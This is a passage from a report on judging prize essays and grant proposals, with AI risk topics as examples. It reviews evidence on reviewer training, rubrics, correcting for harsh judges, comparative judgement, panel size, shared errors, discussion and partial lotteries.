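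The amounts can be misleading. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In at least one earlier round, recommenders could not fund an organisation if they had a conflict of interest. If the same rule applied in 2025, the main track's $46,000 for the institute partly reflects who was allowed to give, and may be weak evidence of what the recommenders thought of it.

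A fund that makes dozens of grants can support projects that only one recommender is enthusiastic about, because some of those recommenders will be right. A contest with one large prize is less able to take that risk. The fund's choices still depend on who happens to be judging, since an unusual project needs only one supporter but gets nothing if that person isn't a recommender that year.

### What agreement data would look like

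Journals could publish scores as well as decisions. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research but does not specialise in AI safety, had 95 evaluations of 49 papers by October 2025 (Reinstein, 2025, *Unjournal data update*). Its *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)* describes calculating Krippendorff's alpha separately for each paper, across seven aspects that evaluators rate. This mainly shows whether evaluators see the same strengths and weaknesses within a paper. Finding out whether they agree on which papers are better requires comparing scores across papers.

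A contest organiser could learn something similar without any extra reading. Suppose eight judges each score all 24 finalists before discussing them. The organiser can split the judges into two groups of four in every possible way and compare the six essays each group would have chosen. The average overlap estimates how many of the same winners another panel of four similar judges would pick. It would underestimate the agreement between full panels of eight, whose average scores contain less noise, and it wouldn't show how the essays would have fared with the broader panel that Thorstad wanted.

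## Preparing judges: rubrics, training and calibration exercises

Before any judge reads an entry, an organiser can write a scoring guide, have the judges practise on sample essays, or ask them to compare essays instead of scoring them. Most evidence on these methods comes from schools, universities and journals. The methods mainly aim to make judges agree, and only a few studies could check whether the judges also became more accurate.

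### Two things called calibration

In essay marking, "calibration" means a norming exercise in which judges score the same few samples and compare results so that they use the scale the same way. Forecasters use the word for how well probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

A norming exercise needs only judges and samples, but probability calibration needs many questions with known answers. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts of 70%, the share that come true will often differ from 70% by ten percentage points or more through luck alone. Norming could teach five judges to put the risk of AI takeover at 20%, but nobody could tell from their agreement whether they were calibrated.

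Training helps people forecast questions whose answers later become known. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that an hour or less of training in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year tournament. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year.

There is much less evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant questions. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise hadn't helped at short range. These results are mildly encouraging, but borders and nuclear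 arsenals have long histories to extrapolate from. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Training judges on short-range questions may improve their forecasts of next year's AI benchmarks without showing the organiser whose assessment of an essay on AI takeover to trust.

### Trials of reviewer training

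In the largest trial, at the medical journal *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 609 reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into three published papers. Reviewers read the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

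| Second paper | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, out of 9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Quality of the review, from 1 to 5 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejection | 76% | 84% | 92% |

In a study by Schroter and colleagues, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers but still missed two thirds of the errors. The gain in review quality was below the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. On the third paper, the trained groups' lead had shrunk to between 0.5 and 0.7 errors and was no longer statistically significant.

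The effect may have lasted, though. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. These figures match the results for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial when the two trained groups are combined. Cochrane still concludes that training may have little or no effect on the overall quality of reviews.

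Training also made verdicts more uniform. If 76% of reviewers reject a paper, two random reviewers give the same verdict 64% of the time; if 92% reject it, they agree 85% of the time. Accuracy rose too, but every paper in the trial was bad and deserved rejection, so a reviewer who had simply become harsher would also have looked more accurate. On the third paper, the difference in rejections between the self-taught and untrained groups was as large as before (91% against 74%), even though the difference in errors found had shrunk. We would expect this if training's effect on harshness lasts longer than its effect on skill.

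A much shorter course seemed to achieve far more. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight and colleagues randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale. Those who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their ICC was 0.89 instead of 0.61. Professors who had served on an average of 19 grant panels knew the scale no better than those who had served on none, although they thought they knew it better.

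The two trials differ mainly in what they asked people to do. Sattler and colleagues showed participants four short descriptions, such as a proposal that "is strong and has at least one moderate weakness", and asked them to recall the matching NIH score, in this case a 5. Participants had just learned those definitions from the video, and they read no full proposals. Reviewers at the *BMJ* had to find flaws in a whole manuscript, months after their training. People can learn a scoring convention in minutes, but one day of training can't give them the knowledge needed to spot a flawed trial design.

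The video could still help with part of the problem. In the imitation NIH reviews, reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses, and shared definitions address that difference. But they don't help when reviewers disagree about whether something is a weakness. Cochrane also has very low confidence in the video's effect on agreement, partly because the trial was so small.

A trial with real proposals was less encouraging. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned 42 reviewers at Norway's Foundation Dam to receive either a general report or a personal one comparing their scores with the whole committee's. Reviewers in the personal group received a second personal report while they could still change their scores. Across 2,398 pairs of reviews, the personal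 reports did not bring scores closer together. Reviewers who received the general report agreed more often on whether a proposal was eligible than those who received personal reports.

Longer contact with an expert doesn't guarantee better reviewing either. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal with experienced ones for their first three reviews, and the mentoring did not improve the new reviewers' later work. None of these trials used speculative arguments. With such arguments, an organiser would also have to decide which errors to plant. They could plant a misquoted experiment or an invalid inference to test the parts of judging that have right answers.

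### Anchored rubrics and norming sessions

A rubric lists the qualities to score and defines each score. An anchored rubric also includes examples, so judges can see what a 4 looks like. In the usual norming session, judges score some samples with the rubric and then learn how others scored them.

Buskes and Chan (2018), in *Implementation of marker training exercises to improve marking reliability and consistency*, tried a training exercise for markers of reflective essays by first-year engineering students in Melbourne. They compared a year without the exercise with three years in which 14 or 15 markers first scored four sample essays on nine criteria. The table shows how many markers gave significantly different marks from each other or from the year as a whole. I calculated the figures for returning markers from the totals.

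| Year | Feedback to markers | Pairs of markers that differed | New markers who differed from the whole | Returning markers who differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No exercise | 29% | 9 of 15 | none returning |
| 2016 | On the total mark | 10% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| 2017 | On each criterion | 8% | 1 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| 2018 | On each criterion, with the coordinator's marks | 12% | 0 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

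The large drop after 2015 is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone was new to the task that year and would have improved somewhat with practice. The results for new markers are more persuasive. Their marks were as scattered as before after feedback on the total mark, but they agreed almost completely after feedback on each criterion. Returning markers showed the opposite pattern. Buskes and Chan suspect that returning markers paid less attention to the feedback, but they have no evidence for this.

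Each marker also read different students' essays, so the study can only show whether markers were equally harsh on average. In the grant and conference data, differences in harshness were a small part of the disagreement, so an exercise that removed those differences would still leave most of the disagreement.

Studies that compare markers' scores with an official score can measure accuracy better. Rethinasamy (2021), in *The Effects of Different Rater Training Procedures*, trained 63 student teachers to mark English essays from a language test. Those who read essays with the official scores attached improved at once, but the effect weakened within a month. Those who scored the essays before seeing the official scores kept their improvement. An organiser should probably have judges commit to a score before showing them anyone else's.

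*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined many studies of rater training, mostly for rating job performance, and found that teaching raters a shared standard improves their accuracy. But accuracy in this research usually means closeness to the scores of a few experts. If those experts overrate vivid writing, judges trained to match them will learn to overrate it too.

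Norming also wears off. Accounting academics from 17 Australian institutions met for eight workshops between 2011 and 2014 to agree on what graduates should be able to do. O'Connell, De Lange and colleagues (2015) found that the workshops reduced the variation between graders and made them more confident. *Achievement Matters* (Hancock, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) reports that agreement slipped when reviewers went home and graded weeks later, so the organisers moved one round of grading to the day after the workshop. The academics quickly agreed on how to judge students' knowledge but took much longer to agree on how to judge written communication. Judging the quality of an argument about AI takeover is presumably more like judging written communication.

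Other evidence from exams is less favourable. Ofqual's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's exams regulator, found the evidence on which features of training help "neither coherent nor strong". In one study it covers, markers who took a university's online training still differed significantly in harshness, and their consistency barely changed. The review's most consistent finding was that rubrics should be clear and no more complicated than necessary. Markers of one English test had four kinds of guidance for each question, but they mostly used one and remained unclear about several important points.

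The closest test on speculative work comes from intelligence analysis. Since the failures over 9/11 and Iraq's weapons, US agencies have had written standards for analysts' reports, on matters such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can apply these standards reliably. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, single raters did poorly, and only groups of at least three could judge a report reliably.

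Even perfect agreement on those standards might not help much. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, object that the agencies adopted them because prominent insiders found them sensible, without testing whether they improve analysis. They suspect that some of the standards make it worse. A rubric for essays on AI risk could have the same problem. If it rewards explicit probabilities, judges will agree more because anyone can see whether an essay contains them, but nobody has shown that such essays are more often right.

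The sample essays that anchor a rubric's scores might also teach judges to reward a particular conclusion, for example if the sample for a 9 argues that AI takeover is likely and the sample for a 3 argues that it isn't. An organiser could reduce this risk by choosing two samples for each score, one arguing each side. The main example of a rubric for speculative arguments is Cooper and colleagues' detailed rubric for critiques, but nobody has compared judges who used it with judges who rated the same critiques without it.

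### Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

If norming fails, an organiser can adjust the scores afterwards. Suppose there are three essays and each judge reads two.

| Essay | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5 | 7 | | 6 | 7 |
| Export controls | 4 | | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Monitoring AI agents | | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The essays all average 6, but the judges don't disagree about their order. Ann prefers the takeover essay to the one on export controls, Cara prefers export controls to monitoring, and Ben prefers takeover to monitoring. The averages are equal because Ann is harsh and Cara is lenient. Ann gave the takeover essay two points less than Ben did, and Cara gave the monitoring essay two points more. Adding two to Ann's scores and subtracting two from Cara's puts all the scores on Ben's scale, and the averages become 7 for takeover, 6 for export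 controls and 5 for monitoring.

Real scores also reflect judges' individual opinions, which makes it hard to estimate how harsh a judge is. John Langford, who chaired ICML's programme in 2012, tried correcting reviewers' scores for harshness and found the result "significantly harmful".

Cortes and Lawrence's variances for NeurIPS scores (1.28 for shared quality, 1.27 for particular opinions and 0.24 for harshness) show how this can happen. The crudest correction subtracts each reviewer's own average. That average partly reflects harshness, but also whether the reviewer happened to get good papers or happened to like them. If papers are assigned at random, the correction helps only when each reviewer reads more than

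1 + (1.28 + 1.27) / 0.24 = 11.6

papers. With five papers each, it would do more harm than good. Methods that use the overlap between reviewers and correct only part of the apparent harshness do better, but they can't gain much when harshness matters so little.

Adding a constant to a judge's scores also can't correct for differences in how widely judges spread their scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a moderate reviewer whose 2 means the same as an extreme reviewer's 1, and whose 3 means the same as the extreme reviewer's 9. Converting the moderate reviewer's scores to the other scale requires subtracting 1 from the 2 but adding 6 to the 3. Without a correction, the extreme reviewer has most of the influence. If the two disagree about which of two essays is better, the moderate reviewer's favourite gets 3 and 1, while the extreme reviewer's favourite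 gets 2 and 9 and wins by 11 points to 4.

An organiser could estimate how widely each judge spreads their scores as well as how harsh they are, but that takes even more scores and still assumes that each judge stretches the scale evenly. Wang and Shah prove that a judge's scores can carry information beyond their order, although many researchers conclude that only the order is informative. Suppose a lenient judge would give the better of two essays 9 and the worse one 8, while a strict judge would give them 3 and 2. If each judge is randomly assigned one of the two essays, the scores are either 9 for the better essay and 2 for the worse, or 3 for the better and 8 for the worse. Always picking the essay with the higher score is therefore right half the time.

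But the gap is 7 points when the higher score is right and 5 when it is wrong. This holds generally. As long as each judge would score the better essay higher, any gap that points the right way is larger than the gap that would have pointed the wrong way. An organiser can exploit this by picking the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap:

probability of picking the higher score = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

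The figure is 94% for a gap of 7 and 92% for a gap of 5. The organiser then picks the better essay 51% of the time. The result is surprising, but few organisers would want to choose winners partly by lot to gain one percentage point.

All these corrections assume that judges would rank the essays in roughly the same order. They can make scores agree more and make decisions fairer to an author who drew a harsh judge, but they can't remove an error that the judges share. They have been tested mainly at conferences, not on speculative essays, where a small panel would produce very few scores from which to estimate each judge's scoring habits.

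### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement avoids the scale altogether. Judges see two texts and say which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a positive strength. If essays A and B have strengths a and b, then

probability that a judge prefers A to B = a / (a + b)

Suppose judges prefer A to B in 10 of 15 comparisons and B to C in 10 of 15. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts that judges would prefer A four times out of five, so an organiser doesn't need to test every pair.

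The strengths describe how predictable the choices are. They don't mean that A is four times as valuable as C, since a judge may be certain that one essay is better even when the difference is small. Sempere's researchers had to say how many times better one document was, and often contradicted themselves. In comparative judgement, judges only have to choose the better document, which is easier but gives a funder less information.

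Reported reliabilities for comparative judgement are high. *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two texts, reaching 0.70 for 100 essays takes 500 to 700 comparisons. If judges as reliable as single NIH reviewers (0.34) scored the essays one at a time, they would reach 0.70 with five readings per essay, or 500 in total. The texts and judges differ too much for a strict comparison, but much of the method's high reliability evidently comes from the number of judgments it collects. Collecting that many is practical for a page of schoolwork but much less so for a 30-page essay on AI risk.

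Some of the highest reliability figures are also inflated. Adaptive versions of the method pair texts that seem about equally good so far, which spares judges comparisons with predictable outcomes. Alastair Pollitt, who developed this approach, reported reliabilities above 0.9. In *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Tom Bramley simulated judges who chose at random, and adaptive pairing still produced a substantial reliability when the true value was zero.

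If judges decided every comparison by coin toss, pairing essays by their earlier results would match first-round winners with each other, and losers with each other. An essay that won again would have beaten another winner, so the model would give it extra credit, and it might never meet the losers again. The scores would spread out, and the usual reliability formula would count this spread as real differences in quality. An organiser can avoid this by pairing essays at random, or by dividing the judges into two groups and checking whether their separate results agree.

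Comparative judgement has a more basic problem when judges value different things. Suppose Ann ranks three essays A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model can only give the essays equal scores, as if every judge had found them equally good. Comparative judgement therefore removes disagreement about the scale but not about what makes an essay good, and it doesn't correct biases the judges share. Gretz and colleagues used direct comparisons to check their scores for short debate arguments, but comparative judgement has not been tested in a comparable way on long essays about AI risk.

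### Scoring the parts before the whole

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a method for choices such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first list the qualities that matter, then assess each one separately, on the facts. They form an overall view only once they have all the assessments. This is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the rest of the evaluation.

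The idea of scoring criteria separately before making an overall judgment goes back to interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had formed a general impression of each recruit, which predicted later performance very badly. Kahneman had them score six traits one at a time. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better, and so did an overall intuitive score when interviewers gave it after the other six. This is evidence of accuracy as well as agreement, because the army could later ask commanders how the soldiers had done.

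How much the method can gain depends on whether the separate scores are really separate. Reviewers for the Australian Research Council had a reliability of about 0.16 on single qualities such as originality. If four such scores reflected the same underlying merit and their errors were unrelated, their average would have a reliability of

(4 × 0.16) / (1 + 3 × 0.16) = 0.43

If one general impression determined all four scores, the average would be no better than any one of them.

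In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes noticing the halo effect when he marked exams. A student who did well on the first essay tended to get the benefit of the doubt on the second. He began marking everyone's first essay before starting on the second, and each student's two marks then differed much more. This made him less confident in his marking, but the earlier consistency had been an illusion. A prize judge could similarly score every essay for sound reasoning before scoring any for originality.

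The evidence from written work is less clear than the evidence from interviews. Ofqual's review was inconclusive on whether scoring separate qualities or giving a single mark produces more reliable marking. Reviewers in the Foundation Dam trial scored each proposal on 13 criteria and overall, and their agreement was still very low. Several judges of speculative work, including Cooper and colleagues' raters and the Open Philanthropy panel, have scored separate qualities, but neither project had a second group give only an overall score. A contest could easily compare the two methods by randomly assigning half the judges to each and having them score existing entries.

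## Combining judges: panel size, averaging and discussion

If judges disagree widely despite training and rubrics, an organiser can have more of them read each essay and average their scores. Averaging cancels part of each judge's individual error, but it is expensive and can't remove a mistake that every judge makes. The organiser can also let the judges discuss the essays, or draw lots between essays that are too close to rank.

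### What another judge adds

Suppose that a share r of the variation in single scores comes from differences between essays, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the differences between essays unchanged and divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. An r of 0.2 is realistic for grant reviewers. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports single-reviewer figures of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and around 0.23 for medical research, although it mentions two studies that found much higher agreement. With three judges, the formula gives (3 × 0.2) / (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.43.

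| Judges per essay | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

Going from one judge to four adds 0.3, and adding another 0.3 takes twelve more judges.

Grant review may need even larger panels than this. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals that carried invented applicant names. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, far more than proposals normally get. With three reviewers, the usual number, overall scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve. Those figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer, so reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

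This estimate is probably too pessimistic for an open essay contest. The NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals, half of them only after revision, so the sample had the restricted range that Erosheva and colleagues warned about. The reviewers also never discussed the proposals. But they all acted as primary reviewers, who normally take the most care, and this may have made them look more reliable than real panels.

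Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with three reviewers reaching a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting earlier grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may be a poor guide to the proposal. Reaching 0.5 on the proposal's significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Essay judges, too, could probably agree more easily about an author's reputation than about whether an argument matters.

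Marcoci and colleagues tested the effect of panel size on more essay-like work. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a version of the US agencies' rubric. They practised together for two hours, then each rated every report over four days without discussing any of them. The "groups" in the results are simple averages of their separate scores.

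| Raters averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The advice to use at least three raters relies on a convention that an ICC above 0.60 is "good". The ICC for three raters is only just above that threshold, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.80. The gains from averaging also aren't an independent test of the Spearman-Brown formula, because the standard calculation of an ICC for averaged scores already uses that formula.

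Raters disagreed widely about whether a report used visual information well. Dropping that criterion from the rubric raised the ICC for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly the same as doubling the number of raters. But the raters also complained that the rubric rewarded ticking boxes. An author who stated a probability without explaining it could score higher than one who tried to explain it and made a mistake. Averaging 15 raters who follow such a rule gives a very reliable score, but not a good measure of the report's quality.

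### When judges share a mistake

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that judges' errors are unrelated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, the error variance of the average, as a fraction of one judge's, is

c + (1 − c)/k

Averaging judges' estimates reduces only the part of the error variance that they don't share, 1 − c, where c is the shared fraction. If c = 0.3, the average of five judges has 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44 of a single judge's error variance, compared with 0.20 if their errors were unrelated. Five such judges are about as accurate as 2.3 independent ones (1/0.44), and a panel of any size is no more accurate than about 3.3 independent judges (1/0.3).

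A panel drawn from one school of thought on AI risk could easily share errors. Judges who learned the subject from the same few authors may all accept a familiar premise too quickly, or all mark down an essay that approaches the problem in an unfamiliar way. A panel of people who consider AI takeover absurd would have its own shared errors.

Errors that judges share are hard to notice because they raise measured agreement. Suppose the true quality of essays has a variance of 1 and each judge's error has a variance of 4. If 30% of that error variance is common to all the judges, the shared error has a variance of 1.2 and looks exactly like real differences in quality between essays.

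| | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reliability of one judge | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Measured reliability of five judges' average | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Share of the variation in the averages that comes from quality | 0.56 | 0.36 |

An organiser who looked only at the ICC would prefer the panel in the right-hand column, although its averages are a less accurate guide to quality. Adding more judges like these could not raise the last figure above 0.45, whereas four independent judges would reach 0.50.

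Nobody has measured c for judges of AI risk essays, because that requires knowing the essays' true quality. Researchers can estimate it for forecasts. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 58 people, mostly ecologists, predicted quantities such as the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef, and researchers later checked 13 of the answers. Before any discussion, the median error was 0.042 for individuals and 0.032 for groups of five to nine. Averaging all 58 people's predictions gave an error of 0.030, hardly better than a typical small group's. If people's errors had been unrelated, the error for all 58 should have been about a third of the small groups' figure.

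As a rough estimate, both results fit a correlation of about 0.5 between forecasters' errors. Some of that correlation comes from shared bad luck, since an unusual season on the reef would surprise all the forecasters. Judges of speculative essays face the same problem if an argument depends on something none of them has thought of.

Choosing judges from different schools of thought can help more than adding judges. Suppose judges' errors correlate at 0.3 within each of two schools but are unrelated between them. Averaging three judges from each school leaves (0.3 + 0.7/3)/2 = 0.27 of a single judge's error variance. Averaging six judges from one school leaves 0.42, and even an unlimited number from that school would leave 0.30.

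This calculation treats the two schools as equally prone to error. If one is right about AI takeover and the other is badly wrong, adding judges from the wrong school makes the panel worse. A funder who is sure which school is right may therefore prefer a narrow panel, but then the judges' agreement is no further evidence that the school is right.

### What discussion does

Judges' scores usually move closer together after discussion, as they did for the raters of critiques and the researchers valuing grants. Neither case had a second group for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the scores had become more accurate or only more similar.

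Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, compared four panels that reviewed the same pool of applications in the imitation NIH reviews. Three reviewers on each panel read an application closely and scored it before the meeting. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, and everyone gave a final score. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement.

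| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The panels reached different conclusions, though a chair who saw only one panel would have seen reviewers begin far apart and reach a reasonable consensus. Three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0 afterward. A fourth panel had already dropped the application.

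The drop in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. The average gap between their highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points after discussion, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Alpha may also have fallen partly because the panels discussed only their stronger applications. Still, there is no sign that discussion brought the panels closer together. A Finnish study that Pier and colleagues cite randomly split 30 reviewers between two panels that judged the same 65 applications, and it also found that discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

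Pier and colleagues think panels' scores diverged partly because each panel developed its own idea of what the numbers meant. On video, they found 71 moments when reviewers justified a score or challenged someone else's. After hearing a colleague praise an application, one reviewer improved its score from 5 to 3 and admitted to having been too harsh.

Discussion can also make a panel's average less accurate by causing reviewers to share errors. If three reviewers' errors are independent before a meeting, the error variance of their average is 0.33 of a single reviewer's. If they talk until their errors correlate at 0.5, the formula for shared errors doubles that fraction to 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67. Discussion would then have to halve each reviewer's error variance for the average to be as accurate as it was before the meeting.

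Discussion probably improves judgments sometimes. A reviewer may have missed a page, or know that an experiment failed to replicate. In the reef study, one forecaster saw the group's estimates and changed an answer of 60 starfish to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14. Judges of an essay could similarly correct a misreading of its main claim, which was the biggest source of disagreement among the raters of critiques. They have less to gain from discussing how plausible a premise is if nobody has new information about it.

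Discussion usually has a modest effect on grant panels' decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Structured methods are designed to let experts exchange information without pressure to agree. The oldest is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In its classic form, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. They never meet, so nobody knows which opinion came from the most senior person.

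The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version that adds a conversation. Judges first study the question and estimate privately. They then see each other's anonymous estimates and discuss the reasons, with a facilitator who encourages a range of views. Each judge then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to score emerging issues, explains that participants should agree on what terms mean but need not agree on the answer.

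Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, measured how much this helps. Five groups of five, mostly psychology graduate students and early-career researchers, estimated the chance that each of 25 published findings would replicate. The study team already knew the replication results. Participants spent about 15 minutes reading privately about each finding and 15 minutes discussing it.

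Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 became more accurate after discussion, 121 became less accurate and 250 stayed the same. The estimates that improved moved an average of 13 percentage points towards the correct answer, and those that worsened moved an average of 11 points away from it. The net gain across all estimates was about 3 points. The average Brier score, which is the squared distance between a probability and the outcome, fell by 0.03. Each person's initial score was between 0.13 and 0.25. On average, the groups' final estimates were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

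The reef study used the same protocol by email and also found a small improvement. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Averaging the estimates reduced the median error from about 0.042 to 0.032, and discussion reduced it further to 0.027, so about two thirds of the total gain came from averaging.

Neither study had a comparison group who reconsidered their answers without seeing other people's. Most of the improvement in Emery Cooper's critique ratings came from rechecking them before she saw any colleague's scores, so a second look may explain part of what these studies attribute to discussion. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research showing that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, but this evidence is hard to apply here because it, too, concerns questions that eventually have answers.

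*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes running journal review in much the same way. The protocol appeals for an essay contest mainly because judges commit to a score before the discussion, so the organiser can measure how far they agreed independently and check whether the discussion changed the winners. The second score is private, so a judge can also listen to a persuasive colleague without having to give in publicly. Nobody has tested whether the protocol leads two separate panels to agree more about speculative essays.

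### Averages and the spread around them

An organiser also has to decide how to combine the scores. If one essay gets 5, 5 and 10 and another gets 5, 6 and 7, the first has the higher mean (6.7 against 6) but the second has the higher median (6 against 5). One enthusiastic judge can raise an essay's mean enough to put it ahead, but the median doesn't reflect how enthusiastic that judge was.

The median protects a panel from an extreme score given by a careless or dishonest judge, but it discards information. If judges' errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores is as accurate as the mean of about 2.2, and the median of five as accurate as the mean of about 3.5. The median can also be less stable. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, point out that changing one of three scores by a point moves the mean by a third of a point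 but can move the median by a whole point. For small panels of honest judges, the mean is usually the better choice, and an organiser can deal with an odd score by asking the judge to explain it.

The mean and median don't show how much judges disagreed. Both are 6 for an essay that everyone scores 6 and for an essay with scores of 3, 6 and 9, but a funder might want to read only the second. Publishing the individual scores would show the difference without extra work.

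Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, suggest one way to use the spread. A funder takes the range from each candidate's lowest score to its highest, and ranks one candidate above another only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann, Ben and Cara's scores for five essays had these ranges:

| Essay | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 7 | 6 to 8 |
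| AI takeover | 6 | 3 to 9 |
| Bargaining between AI systems | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Moral status of AI systems | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Export controls on chips | 3 | 2 to 4 |

The essay on monitoring ranks above those on moral status and export controls. The other eight pairs of essays are too close to rank.

This rule is simple, but a larger panel would be able to rank fewer essays under it, because adding judges can widen a range but never narrow it. The uncertainty in an average, by contrast, shrinks as judges are added. In this example the noise in a single score has a variance of 3, so the standard error of an essay's average is 1 point with three judges and about 0.6 with eight. An organiser should estimate the noise from all the essays together, because three judges can easily agree by luck, which makes their scores a poor guide to how controversial any one essay is.

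### Lotteries among close candidates

When proposals are too close to rank, some funders draw lots. In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject weak proposals, and the funder then chooses at random among some or all of the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013. The British Academy and several other funders draw from all proposals above a quality threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation funds proposals that are clearly above the funding line and draws only among those whose estimated quality is too uncertain to place them above or below it.

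A lottery doesn't choose better projects on average. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who trusts a complete statistical model of its reviewers' errors can always do at least as well by picking the candidates with the highest expected value. Their argument for randomising applies to a funder with no such model. Suppose two essays are indistinguishable and there is one prize. If the organiser always picks the first, the better essay may have no chance of winning. Tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance, whichever one it is. Guarding against the worst case in this way is reasonable for speculative work, where nobody has a trusted model of the errors.

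The usual designs also keep some of the arbitrariness they are meant to remove. Goldberg and colleagues describe a case with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other award. If one reviewer raises the fourth-ranked proposal's score by a point, it joins the draw, and its chance rises from zero to one third. In data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance by more than 0.3 under these designs.

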